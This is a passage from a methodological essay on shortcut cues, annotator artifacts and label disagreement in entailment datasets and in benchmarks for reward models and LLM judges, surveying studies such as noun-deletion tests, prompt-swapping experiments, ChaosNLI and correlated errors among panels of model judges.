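A high hypothesis-only score is good evidence of artifacts, but a low one doesn't prove that a dataset is free of them. For example, the answer in an entailment test might be "entailment" whenever the word "red" occurs in both sentences or in neither, and "not entailment" whenever it occurs in just one. If the four combinations are equally common, a system that sees only the hypothesis or only the premise scores 50%, but a system that sees both sentences can score 100% just by checking each for "red".

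In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built artificial datasets with trivial patterns that no partial-input baseline could detect. They then looked for similar patterns in SNLI and found that a hypothesis-only model with access to some trivial patterns in the premise could solve 15% of the items previously considered hard.

Gururangan and colleagues report a cue of this type but don't treat it as a separate problem. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailment items, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory items. If the three labels are equally common, a system that answers "entailment" whenever it sees this overlap is right on about 96% of those items. The rule has little to do with meaning, since "the man bit the dog" and "the dog bit the man" contain the same words. A hypothesis-only baseline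 can't detect the cue, because that requires comparing the two sentences.

### Entailment cues and current language models

The systems of 2018 were trained on SNLI or MultiNLI, whereas large language models usually do the task without training on the benchmark. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, asked whether the cues still matter. They deleted all the nouns from the test items and gave what was left to eight language models and to older systems trained on the task. "The committee never approved the budget" becomes "The never approved the". A reader can't tell what this is about, but "never" still hints at a contradiction.

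They measured how much of each system's above-chance performance survived:

R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

OLMo 3 32B, a model whose training data are public, scored 89% on intact MultiNLI items and roughly 73% without nouns, keeping 70% of its margin over chance. On ANLI, whose annotators tried to write hypotheses that would fool strong models, it scored 62% on intact items and about 39% without nouns, keeping only 19% of its margin. Every system that answered directly kept more of its margin on MultiNLI (36–72%) than on ANLI (14–29%), and model size made little difference.

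Removing nouns can easily make raw accuracy misleading, because some models then tend to give one answer whatever the item. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MultiNLI items, and judging by raw accuracy, it appeared to keep 22% of its margin. After Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score to remove the constant preference, the figure was 49%.

The models may do well on MultiNLI because they recognise the items, which have been online for years, or because the surviving words contain enough cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found little support for recognition. They searched a public OLMo training corpus for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks and found matches for the premises of 21% of MultiNLI items and more than 70% of items in ANLI's first two rounds. Yet performance collapsed on ANLI, whose source texts are more exposed. They also checked whether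 performance held up better on items with exposed premises. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, compared with about 4 expected by chance, and the differences went in both directions.

The evidence for cues is better, though uneven. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a hypothesis-only classifier to split MultiNLI into easy and hard items, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. For the three language models that coped best with missing nouns, removing the nouns reduced accuracy less on easy items than on hard ones. The pattern reversed when they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not", "no" and "never", as one would expect if those small words carry the cues. But the commercially hosted models mostly showed no such effect on MultiNLI, and GPT-4o lost more accuracy on the easy items.

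To rule out memorisation, researchers made 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, 168 in the style of MultiNLI and 148 under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their margin on the MultiNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, the seven models tested kept more of it on the cue-free items. The comparison is imperfect because the cue-free hypotheses are also longer and most items had a single volunteer annotator.

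But the models scored 93–98% on the intact items with no known cue, so they can draw the inference without one. An artifact therefore means that the benchmark gives the same score to a system that infers and a system that relies on cues. It doesn't show that the tested system is unable to infer.

Grok 4.7, the only model in the study that reasons before it answers, departs from the main pattern. It kept 43% of its margin on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, and on intact items it did better on ANLI than on MultiNLI (78% against 72%). One model on 400 items per task is too little evidence to conclude that reasoning frees a model from shortcuts. On the new items it behaved like the others, keeping 50% of its margin in the MultiNLI style and 42% without cues.

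Language models also readily reproduce the habits of human annotators when asked to write in the same style. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral recreate part of SNLI. Hypothesis-only classifiers then labelled 86–96% of the model-written items correctly. The comparison with SNLI's 67% isn't quite fair, because that figure came from fastText, a weaker classifier, but replacing crowdworkers with models clearly didn't remove the artifacts. This matters for judge benchmarks because language models write most of the responses in them and are often asked to write the wrong ones.

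### Hiding the question from a reward model

A test that asks for a choice between two responses can also be answered correctly without reading the whole item. In the story cloze task, a system picks the right ending for a short story from two candidates. Gururangan and colleagues recall that models trained on the endings alone matched the best results at the time.

In most published experiments on judges, researchers hide or swap the prompt given to an already trained reward model, which shows how much that model depends on the prompt. Training a classifier on a benchmark's responses alone would instead show how well the correct answers can be predicted from the wording of the responses.

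In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models for mathematics by running best-of-n selection and checking whether the highest-scoring solution was correct. They repeated the selection with the question hidden, and again with questions shuffled so that each set of solutions appeared under the wrong question. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

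| Reward model | No selection | Own question | Question hidden | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, n = 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork 7B, n = 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 8B, scores the outcome, n = 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 8B, scores each step, n = 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise how little accuracy the Skywork models lose without the question. The smaller model fell only from 66.5% to 66.1%, but selection had raised accuracy by just 2.1 points, so it lost about a fifth of its benefit. The Llama models had more to gain because they selected among the solutions of a much weaker writer, and they lost 3.0 of 10.4 points and 1.9 of 8.2. Across the four rows, the reward models still kept between 71% and 93% of their benefit without seeing the question.

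The last column suggests that the reward models use the question when there is one, because a wrong question did more harm than a missing one. It removed most of the benefit of selection for the larger Skywork model, and with the Llama models the selected solutions were worse than unselected ones. Changing the numbers in a question also moved a Skywork model's scores more than deleting the question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The models can often manage without the question, probably because a worked solution repeats much of it. Someone who reads "the 12 apples cost 3 dollars each, so the total is 35 dollars" can find the error without the original problem.

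### Swapping the prompt

Mathematics may be a special case, since so much of a solution's quality is visible in its steps. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked at general preference data. They measured the gap between an 8-billion-parameter reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, then replaced the prompt with randomly drawn ones and measured it again. The gaps stayed centred on their original values.

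They trace this to the way reward models learn. Bradley–Terry training rewards a larger gap between the two responses in each pair. Because nearly every pair in the training data has its own two responses, a model can widen the gaps by learning which responses look good, without learning how they relate to their prompts. Mao and colleagues express this by splitting the reward into two parts:

r(prompt, response) = prompt-related reward + prompt-free reward

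The prompt-free part is the same for a given response whatever the prompt. If it dominates, the model can rank its training pairs perfectly and still fail when a different prompt should reverse the preference. The researchers argue that standard training allows this, and they propose a method that uses the prompt-free gap to decide which training pairs to prioritise. However, the demonstration with swapped prompts covers only one model, on two datasets that were part of its training data. The model may have partly memorised which responses people chose, in which case the gap would persist under almost any change to the prompt.

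Another experiment with wrong prompts seems to contradict this one. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of selecting training data with reward models, scored each response under its own prompt and under four random prompts from other conversations. If the match between prompt and response made no difference, a response would score highest under its own prompt 20% of the time. With seven reward models, 88–99% of responses did. The wrong prompts lowered scores by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average, and even related prompts that asked for something else lowered them by 1.1 to 2.6. When the researchers replaced every response with the same stock reply, the original prompt won only about 20% of the time, so the models were responding to the match and not just scoring certain prompts higher.

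Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that a test based on reward gaps cancels any change that affects both responses equally. Some invented scores show how both results can hold:

| Prompt | Response A | Response B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own prompt | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong prompt | −3.0 | −4.0 | 1.0 |

Both scores fall by five points under the wrong prompt, so the model is sensitive to the prompt, but it still prefers A to B by the same margin. Accuracy on a judge benchmark depends only on which response scores higher, so the *Poolwise* result doesn't show that reward models need the prompt to choose between two responses on the same topic. Under an unrelated prompt, there may be no right answer about which response is better.

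A fairer test pairs the same responses with several prompts, each of which has a different best response. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains 1,097 such sets. For each set, language models wrote four responses to one request in clearly different styles, varying in qualities such as formality, length and technicality. For each response, another model then wrote a new prompt that made that response the best of the four. In a set on the meaning of "armed robbery", a short, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one suits a community workshop for teenagers.

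Each of the four responses is correct for exactly one of the four prompts, so a judge that ignores the prompt does no better than chance. If it ranks the responses in the same order every time, the correct one is first under one prompt, second under another, then third and fourth. The correct response then wins 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 of the 12 comparisons, or 50%, and the judge picks it as the best of four 25% of the time. The highest scores among the 24 judges that Zhou and Li tested were 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on picking the best of four.

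Good judges therefore do use the prompt to choose between responses, although they often fail. The test covers differences in style but not in content. The model that wrote the prompts could also see all four responses and may have echoed their wording, which would let a judge succeed by matching vocabulary. Even so, the design does for prompts what Gururangan and colleagues recommended for cue words, because a formal tone or a long answer is right under some prompts and wrong under others.

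### The baseline that is missing

There appears to be no published response-only baseline for RewardBench, RewardBench 2 or JudgeBench, though there could be one in an appendix. Entailment researchers had a comparable result for SNLI three years after the corpus appeared.

RewardBench has at least one known shortcut that lets a judge choose correctly from the responses alone. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the correct solutions in RewardBench's mathematics pairs put the final answer in a box command, while the incorrect ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A short program that looks for the box could solve these pairs without doing any mathematics. The answer format may also explain why two small reward models scored at opposite extremes on this subset, and it is a more specific possible explanation than a general difference between human and machine writing.

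*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a full baseline. It tests whether judges can predict what a particular user wants. A language model wrote the chosen response to satisfy that user's criteria and the rejected response to avoid them. To check for shortcuts, Ma and colleagues trained two simple classifiers. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and the other used five measurements, including length, average sentence length and punctuation. Their accuracy ranged from 61% to 65%, depending on the subject area.

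Ma and colleagues conclude that style doesn't reliably separate the responses, because neither classifier exceeded 65%. Entailment researchers would treat 65%, against a chance level of 50%, as a sign of artifacts. That score is also close to those of real judges. On questions about arts and entertainment, the function-word classifier scored 65.0%, higher than nine of the 17 general-purpose judges in the main comparison. This ranking is rough, because the classifier had the advantage of training on the benchmark itself and was tested on only about 150 arts questions.

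The existence of these cues doesn't show that the judges use them. When another model paraphrased every response, the average accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. This is reasonable evidence that the reward models don't depend on exact wording, but a paraphrase may preserve length and structure, which they could still use.

Some researchers who build smaller benchmarks have started to look for shortcuts systematically. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how sensitive judges are to the wording of their instructions, reports the scores of simple baselines that would do well if its construction were flawed. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, audit a preference test for descriptions of emotion.

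An invented example shows what a baseline would add. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 pairs, and a system that sees only the responses picks the right one in 700 pairs. A judge that sees the whole item scores 92% overall and 97% on those 700.

| Pairs | Number | Judge correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-only system right | 700 | 679 | 97% |
| Response-only system wrong | 300 | 241 | about 80% |
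| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

The judge makes 59 of its 80 mistakes on the smaller group. A second judge with 90% accuracy on both groups would have a lower overall score but would be the better choice for anyone whose data lack the benchmark's cues. In all 300 pairs, whatever the response-only system relied on pointed to the wrong response, so these pairs, like SNLI's hard items, aren't a neutral test. The first judge's accuracy on pairs without any cues is probably somewhere between its accuracies on the two groups.

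A reliable baseline is harder to get than it was for SNLI, which came with a large training set. On JudgeBench, a classifier would have to learn cues from a few hundred examples. A researcher can avoid training by using an existing reward model with the prompt blanked out, but the model was not built for such input. The noun-deletion experiments show how much unfamiliar input alone can distort the scores.

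### When a good response-only score is legitimate

In entailment, hiding the premise should make the task impossible, apart from odd cases such as a hypothesis that contradicts itself. Judging is different because some responses are bad under any prompt. If a response contains an invented quotation, a failed calculation or gibberish, a competent judge should mark it down without knowing what the user asked. Ma and colleagues give a similar explanation for why judges reached 70–75% on their benchmark without information about the user. They say that what one user wants overlaps with what nearly everyone wants, such as a clear structure and practical advice.

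Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a parallel in BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions that come with evidence passages. Language models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence, even though the wording of the questions did not reveal the answers. The models had most likely already learned the answers. That is a problem for a test of reading, but the knowledge is real. A judge that recognises a false claim in a response without seeing the prompt is also using real knowledge, which is part of its job.

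So the meaning of a response-only score depends on how the wrong responses went wrong:

| Fault in the wrong response | Examples | Can a good judge find it without the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| It answers a slightly different request | Most of LLMBar's adversarial pairs, Focus in RewardBench 2 | No, because it may be a perfectly good answer to that request |
| It contains a false statement | Factuality in RewardBench 2 | Often |
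| It reaches the wrong result | JudgeBench, mathematics in both versions of RewardBench | Sometimes, if the response restates the problem |
| It refuses or complies when it shouldn't | Safety in both versions of RewardBench | Sometimes, since a response that complies usually reveals the request |

How to interpret a response-only system's success also depends on the type of system. A strong language model that succeeds without the prompt may have found real errors in the responses. A classifier that uses only length, punctuation and the frequency of "the" can't detect such errors, so its success points to an artifact or, at best, a rough correlate of quality.

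The best items to test first would be those that include responses to a different request. With the prompt hidden, a fair judge has no basis for preferring any response, so its accuracy should fall to 50% on LLMBar's pairs and to 25% on RewardBench 2's Focus items, which have four responses each. Accuracy clearly above these levels would have to come from the way the responses were produced. On LLMBar, the test would show whether a judge can get the adversarial pairs right by picking the less polished response.

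## Whose judgement the labels record

A gold label depends on who or what assigned it as well as on the item. If a few people write most of a dataset, a system can learn their style instead of the task. When competent annotators disagree about an item, a single label hides the disagreement. A language model that supplies the labels may make the same mistakes as the models later tested against them.

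### A few writers and many items

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether systems learn the personal habits of annotators. They used BERT, an early language model from Google, and three datasets that record who wrote each item: MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests, OpenBookQA (science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). Only 84 people wrote OpenBookQA's 5,457 questions, and one of them wrote 24%.

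When the researchers gave BERT a code identifying each item's writer, accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI and from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could be due to chance. The code carries no information about what an item means, so any real gain must come from the writers' habits. BERT could also identify some writers from their text alone. For the five most productive writers in CommonsenseQA, it reached F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91 (F1 combines missed and false identifications, and 1 is perfect). In MultiNLI the scores stayed below 0.5.

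Geva and colleagues then withheld all the items by five less productive writers from BERT's training data, tested it on those items, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for the withheld writers in each of five trials, though the test sets had only about 40 to 130 questions. On MultiNLI, it ranged from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher.

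A drop in accuracy might only mean that the withheld writers' questions were harder. To check this, the researchers withheld one prolific writer's items at a time, then moved 10–30% of them into the training data. If the items were simply hard, this should have changed accuracy little. Accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but hardly rose on MultiNLI.

Personal style matters little in MultiNLI, which had hundreds of writers, yet its hypotheses often reveal their labels. These artifacts probably come from habits that many workers share, such as negating the premise to write a contradiction. Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for training and test items, which would deal with personal style but not with habits that the new writers share with the old ones.

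### Reward models favour their relatives

Language models write most of the responses in judge benchmarks, and a single model can write far more than any crowdworker. Malik and colleagues looked for a related problem, in which a reward model favours text from the language model it was built on. They collected eight models' responses to 977 prompts. Since some of these models write better than others, the researchers compared how different reward models ranked the same responses.

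Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did. The same was true for Qwen and for Tulu, a family of models that is itself built on Llama. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it persisted when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which include Tulu's own responses, also favoured Tulu more than those trained on another dataset did.

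A benchmark whose chosen responses come mostly from one family would therefore give reward models from that family an advantage. Malik and colleagues drew on 20 models for RewardBench 2 partly for this reason. A varied pool spreads the advantage across families, but individual items still favour one family or another. Taking every response to a prompt from the same model, as they did for Precise Instruction Following, removes the advantage. Reporting a judge's accuracy separately on responses from families that had no part in its base model or training data would be the closest equivalent to testing on unseen writers.

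### Disagreement that more labels don't remove

When annotators disagree, benchmark builders usually treat the minority votes as mistakes and keep the majority label. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested this assumption. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five entailment datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and one of the RTE sets, and showed each pair to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise. After discarding unreliable workers' ratings and a few pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

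If disagreement is only noise, the ratings of a pair should cluster around one value, as repeated measurements of a length do. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, a single bell curve and a mixture that could use several. They then checked which model better predicted the held-back ratings. For most pairs the mixture had no advantage. Where the two differed, the mixture nearly always did better, so the extra peaks reappeared in the held-back ratings. The disagreements also persisted when the researchers varied how much context people saw.

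An extra peak can appear even when readers don't fall into two groups, because ratings that bunch up at one end of the slider form a lopsided distribution, which two curves can fit better than one. But a lopsided pattern that recurs with new ratings isn't random error, and a single label doesn't capture it.

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new annotations for each of 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI items, using the usual three labels. They chose items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. About 40% of the workers who applied failed an entry test of five easy items, and the researchers blocked others who later did badly on hidden easy items, so carelessness probably explains little of the disagreement. The new majority label differed from the old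 gold label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MultiNLI items. These changes affect about 4% and 5% of the original full development sets.

A majority label doesn't show how annotators' answers were divided. In one item, the premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." Three of the original annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral, so the gold label was entailment. Of the 100 new annotators, 50 chose entailment, 50 chose neutral and nobody chose contradiction. A system that answers "neutral" agrees with half of the new annotators, but it gets the same zero as a system that answers "contradiction".

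With only five annotators, the label often depends on who is asked. If 60% of all readers would choose entailment and 40% neutral, a random group of five has a majority for neutral about 32% of the time. Even with 100 labels per item, the majority can change when different people are asked. Nie and colleagues collected a second set of 100 labels, from different people, for each of 200 SNLI items and 200 MultiNLI items. The two majorities matched on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MultiNLI items.

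Strong systems also make many of their errors on disputed items. The best models of 2020 scored about 90% on the items with the most human agreement and about 50% on those with the least. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, had got wrong, and found some room for interpretation in all of them. In one, the speaker says that you could annex Cuba but "they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The gold label is "contradiction", but the model answered "neutral", as did 31 of 100 people. In another, 66 people agreed with the model's answer and 32 with the gold label.

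Replacing the old labels can also change the apparent gap between two models. On ChaosNLI's MultiNLI items, Llama 3.1 70B scored 57.7% and Mixtral 8x7B scored 54.0% against the original labels. Against the new majority labels, they scored 67.5% and 51.5%, so the gap grew from 3.7 points to 16.

### How many labels it takes

Few projects can afford 100 labels per item. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained a small language model to predict how people's votes on an item would split, using labels from between 3 and 100 ChaosNLI annotators per item. Kohli tested the model on other items, measuring how well it matched the human split and how well it identified which items people dispute. The table shows what share of the improvement from a single majority label to 100 labels was achieved with each number of labels.

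| Labels per item | Matching the human split | Identifying disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

About 10 labels per item are enough to measure the match to the human split, but measuring how disputed an item is takes 20 to 50. The match depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Measuring how disputed an item is also requires the smaller shares. Suppose 62% of people choose entailment, 25% neutral and 13% contradiction. Three annotators will miss the contradiction reading about 66% of the time, ten will miss it 25% of the time and twenty 6%.

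Kohli also tried label smoothing, a substitute that needs no vote counts because it adds the same amount of doubt to every majority label. With smoothed labels, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.45 to 0.49, no better than with plain majority labels. With real vote shares it was 0.64. This makes sense, because a model can't learn which items people dispute from labels that treat all items as equally doubtful.

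The exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere, since ChaosNLI consists mostly of items selected for disagreement. But a rougher experiment on conversations rated for safety showed the same difference: three labels gave 90% of the improvement on the first measure and 62% on the second.

### Ties and close calls in preference data

People who compare two responses have more room to disagree than people who label an entailment pair, because they may value different qualities. Much of the disagreement is about whether there is a winner. On MT-Bench, people agreed far more often once ties were left out. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports the same pattern for five annotators who compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the cases where two annotators differed, one had declared a tie and the other had picked a winner. Their chance-corrected agreement was moderate, at 0.47.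 The study excluded a sixth annotator for agreeing less with the others, which necessarily raised the measured agreement.

People also disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, ten participants judged the same responses again after three days. They preferred the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. Where they had originally called one response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases, or 59%. These small samples suggest that no judge could reliably predict such slight preferences, because the people who expressed them often didn't repeat them.

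The majority verdict may also differ between groups of annotators. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares two pools of annotators who judged the same items in MultiPref, a preference dataset. Both pools were internally unanimous on only 27.6% of the items, and they gave different verdicts on 9.2% of those. The paper treats 9.2% as a minimum because unanimous items are easier, though other ways of counting give figures from 2.5% to 29.8%. Changing the pool did not alter a ranking of six models, but a change of the same size would alter a ranking of ten models with a probability of 0.86.

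Many benchmark builders leave out close calls. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on pairs where the person called one response much better. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that also handle images and other media, dropped 15% of its samples because annotators reached no consensus. Excluding them makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the score then measures a judge's performance only on clear cases.

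The effect on the reported figure can be large. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, reports that its automatic judge picks the same winner as people 72.4% of the time. That figure covers only the 2,990 of 4,270 human judgements that named a winner. The judge hardly ever declares a tie, because its scores for two submissions are almost never exactly equal. Counting every human tie as a disagreement would lower its agreement to about 51%. That would be too harsh if the judge's margin is small whenever people see a tie, and the paper recommends treating margins below two points as ties. The judge agreed with people about half the time when its margin was below two points, and 87% of the time when it was above ten.

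*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* instead keeps the disagreement by scoring each judge against each of the five annotators. A judge whose verdict on a pair matches three of them gets three fifths of the credit.

### What RewardBench 2 does with ties

Malik and colleagues gave ties their own domain, with 102 prompts that have several equally correct answers. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and endless wrong ones. A judge should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one correct answer to another. The domain's score combines two checks:

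1. Does every correct answer score higher than every wrong answer?
2. Is the gap between the correct and the wrong answers larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers?

With invented scores, the checks work like this:

| Judge | "Red" | "Green" | "Violet" | "Brown" (wrong) | Lowest correct minus wrong | Highest minus lowest correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
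| B | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Both judges pass the first check, but only judge A passes the second. If developers trained a language model with judge B, the model would gain more by switching from "violet" to "red" than by switching from "brown" to "violet". It might learn to answer "red" every time.

Ordinary accuracy on pairs can't detect this fault, so the domain is a useful addition. However, its ties are based on known facts, such as facts about colours, and it contains no pairs on which people are divided. Malik and colleagues also avoided such pairs in RewardBench 2's Safety domain. They excluded four kinds of request, including subjective questions and requests that treat the model as human, because people still debate how a model should respond to them.

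### Nine models, about two votes

A panel of language models is a cheaper alternative to a crowd. Several models vote on each item, in the hope that their mistakes cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models labelled 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI, where the correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. They also judged 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench.

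Voting helps most when the voters make different mistakes. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same items. The average across all 36 pairs on the MultiNLI items was 0.391.

A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. Suppose that k judges have errors with the same variance v, and that every two of them have the same correlation φ. The average of their errors then has the variance

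(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

For n independent judges, the variance would be v / n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

The nine judges would be worth nine votes if their errors were uncorrelated and one vote if their errors were identical. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because their combined worth can never exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes, and the first five judges already provide 1.96 on average.

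The table compares the panel's majority vote with its best member. It also gives the accuracy Kohli predicted if judges with the same individual error rates voted independently. The third task, αNLI, is to choose which of two explanations better connects two events in a story.

| Items | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
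| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| αNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MultiNLI, by 0.2 points. This comparison is slightly unfair to panels, since identifying the best judge requires the correct answers. But on every dataset the panel fell far short of the prediction for judges with independent errors, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes didn't reliably close the gap. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors on MultiNLI more alike, reducing the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 independent votes.

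Choosing models from different developers helped little. Errors were almost as strongly correlated between models from different developers (0.389 on average) as between models from the same developer (about 0.436). The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Item difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains only a little of the correlation between the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of disagreement, the average correlation fell to 0.06. But many of the shared errors may not be errors. All nine judges were marked wrong on 51 of the MultiNLI items, but 36 of these were among the third of items that people disputed most, and on average 35% of people had given the panel's answer. The judges may share a reasonable minority reading, but this can't be the whole explanation,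 because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

Wrong gold labels could have a similar effect on RewardBench. If a label is wrong, nine good judges will all appear to make the same mistake. Suppose that 3% of the labels are wrong and that each judge independently misjudges 5% of the pairs. The calculated correlation between the judges' errors would be about 0.33, and the panel would seem to be worth about 2.5 independent votes, although the judges' real mistakes were unrelated. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.44. Nobody knows how many of these labels are wrong, but a few percent would be enough to make the panel look much less independent than it is.

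### When models supply the gold labels

Correlated errors are a bigger problem when a panel supplies the gold labels. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 MultiNLI items, and the human majority disagreed with them on 29 of these, or 9%. If a benchmark builder kept only the unanimous items and used the panel's answers as gold labels, a judge that always agreed with the human majority would score 91%, while one that copied the panel would score 100%.

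Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that their labels are correct. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) derives preference labels for legal answers from a language model's assessments and checks them by repeating the process with other models. The direction of the preference stayed the same for 91.7% of pairs and reversed for only 1.2%. This is good evidence that the choice of model hardly affects the labels, but the result could be the same if all the models misread the same legal point.

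RewardBench 2 uses two models to label responses in its Factuality domain. GPT-4o first sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set of four. Malik and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed and spot-checked the rest. Kohli used the older RewardBench instead, because testing models against labels from the same model families would be circular.

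The published scores suggest that the circularity is weaker than feared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3% on Factuality, even though the benchmark kept only items that had passed Claude's own check. Several reward models did better, and the best judge in the main results reached 87.2%. Claude had picked the most accurate response when it checked the labels, but in the benchmark it had to pick the best response or rate each one, and this change of task may explain the difference. In any case, helping to determine the labels didn't guarantee a high score. GPT-4o, Claude and the tested judges could still share errors, which would raise the scores of all of them.

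### Labels from programs and answer keys

One way to avoid relying on opinions is to use labels that a program can check or that come from a known answer. This works well against disagreement between annotators, because a program gives the same result every time. It also helps against shared mistakes, as long as no model is involved in the checking. RewardBench 2's mathematics labels began as a majority answer among models, and another model, Llama 3.1 8B, graded responses against it. Without the hand check that followed, a wrong answer common among the models could have become the gold label.

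Such labels don't control for the style of the responses. The mathematics pairs in the first RewardBench have known answers, but their right and wrong solutions come from different sources, so differences in style can reveal which solution is right. Preventing this requires control over who writes the responses.

Programs can also check only part of what makes a response good. In RewardBench 2's Precise Instruction Following domain, the program tests only the constraint added to the prompt. Malik and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious whether a poor response that meets the constraint is better than a good one that misses it. They dropped the strictest constraints, including one that required each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, because responses that obeyed them were often much worse. They also checked by hand that meeting the constraint hadn't spoiled the chosen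 responses. The labels are clear partly because the researchers left out cases where people would have had to weigh one quality against another. It is just as hard for a program to check tone, tact, or which of two correct answers is more useful.

Whose judgement the labels record would matter less if the judges that recognise correct answers were also the best at predicting people's preferences. Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models on both halves of an earlier benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. One half uses problems with checkable answers, and the other uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models. Scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.93 across all 17 models, but the published scores give about 0.63 without three deliberately bad models, which the researchers had trained on reversed preferences and which did poorly on nearly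 everything. Some of that drop may be noise, since the other 14 all scored between 59.5% and 63.5% on the votes. Two of them tied at 63.5% on the votes, although one had scored 60.8% on the checkable answers and the other 64.2%.

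## High accuracy alongside failures on small changes

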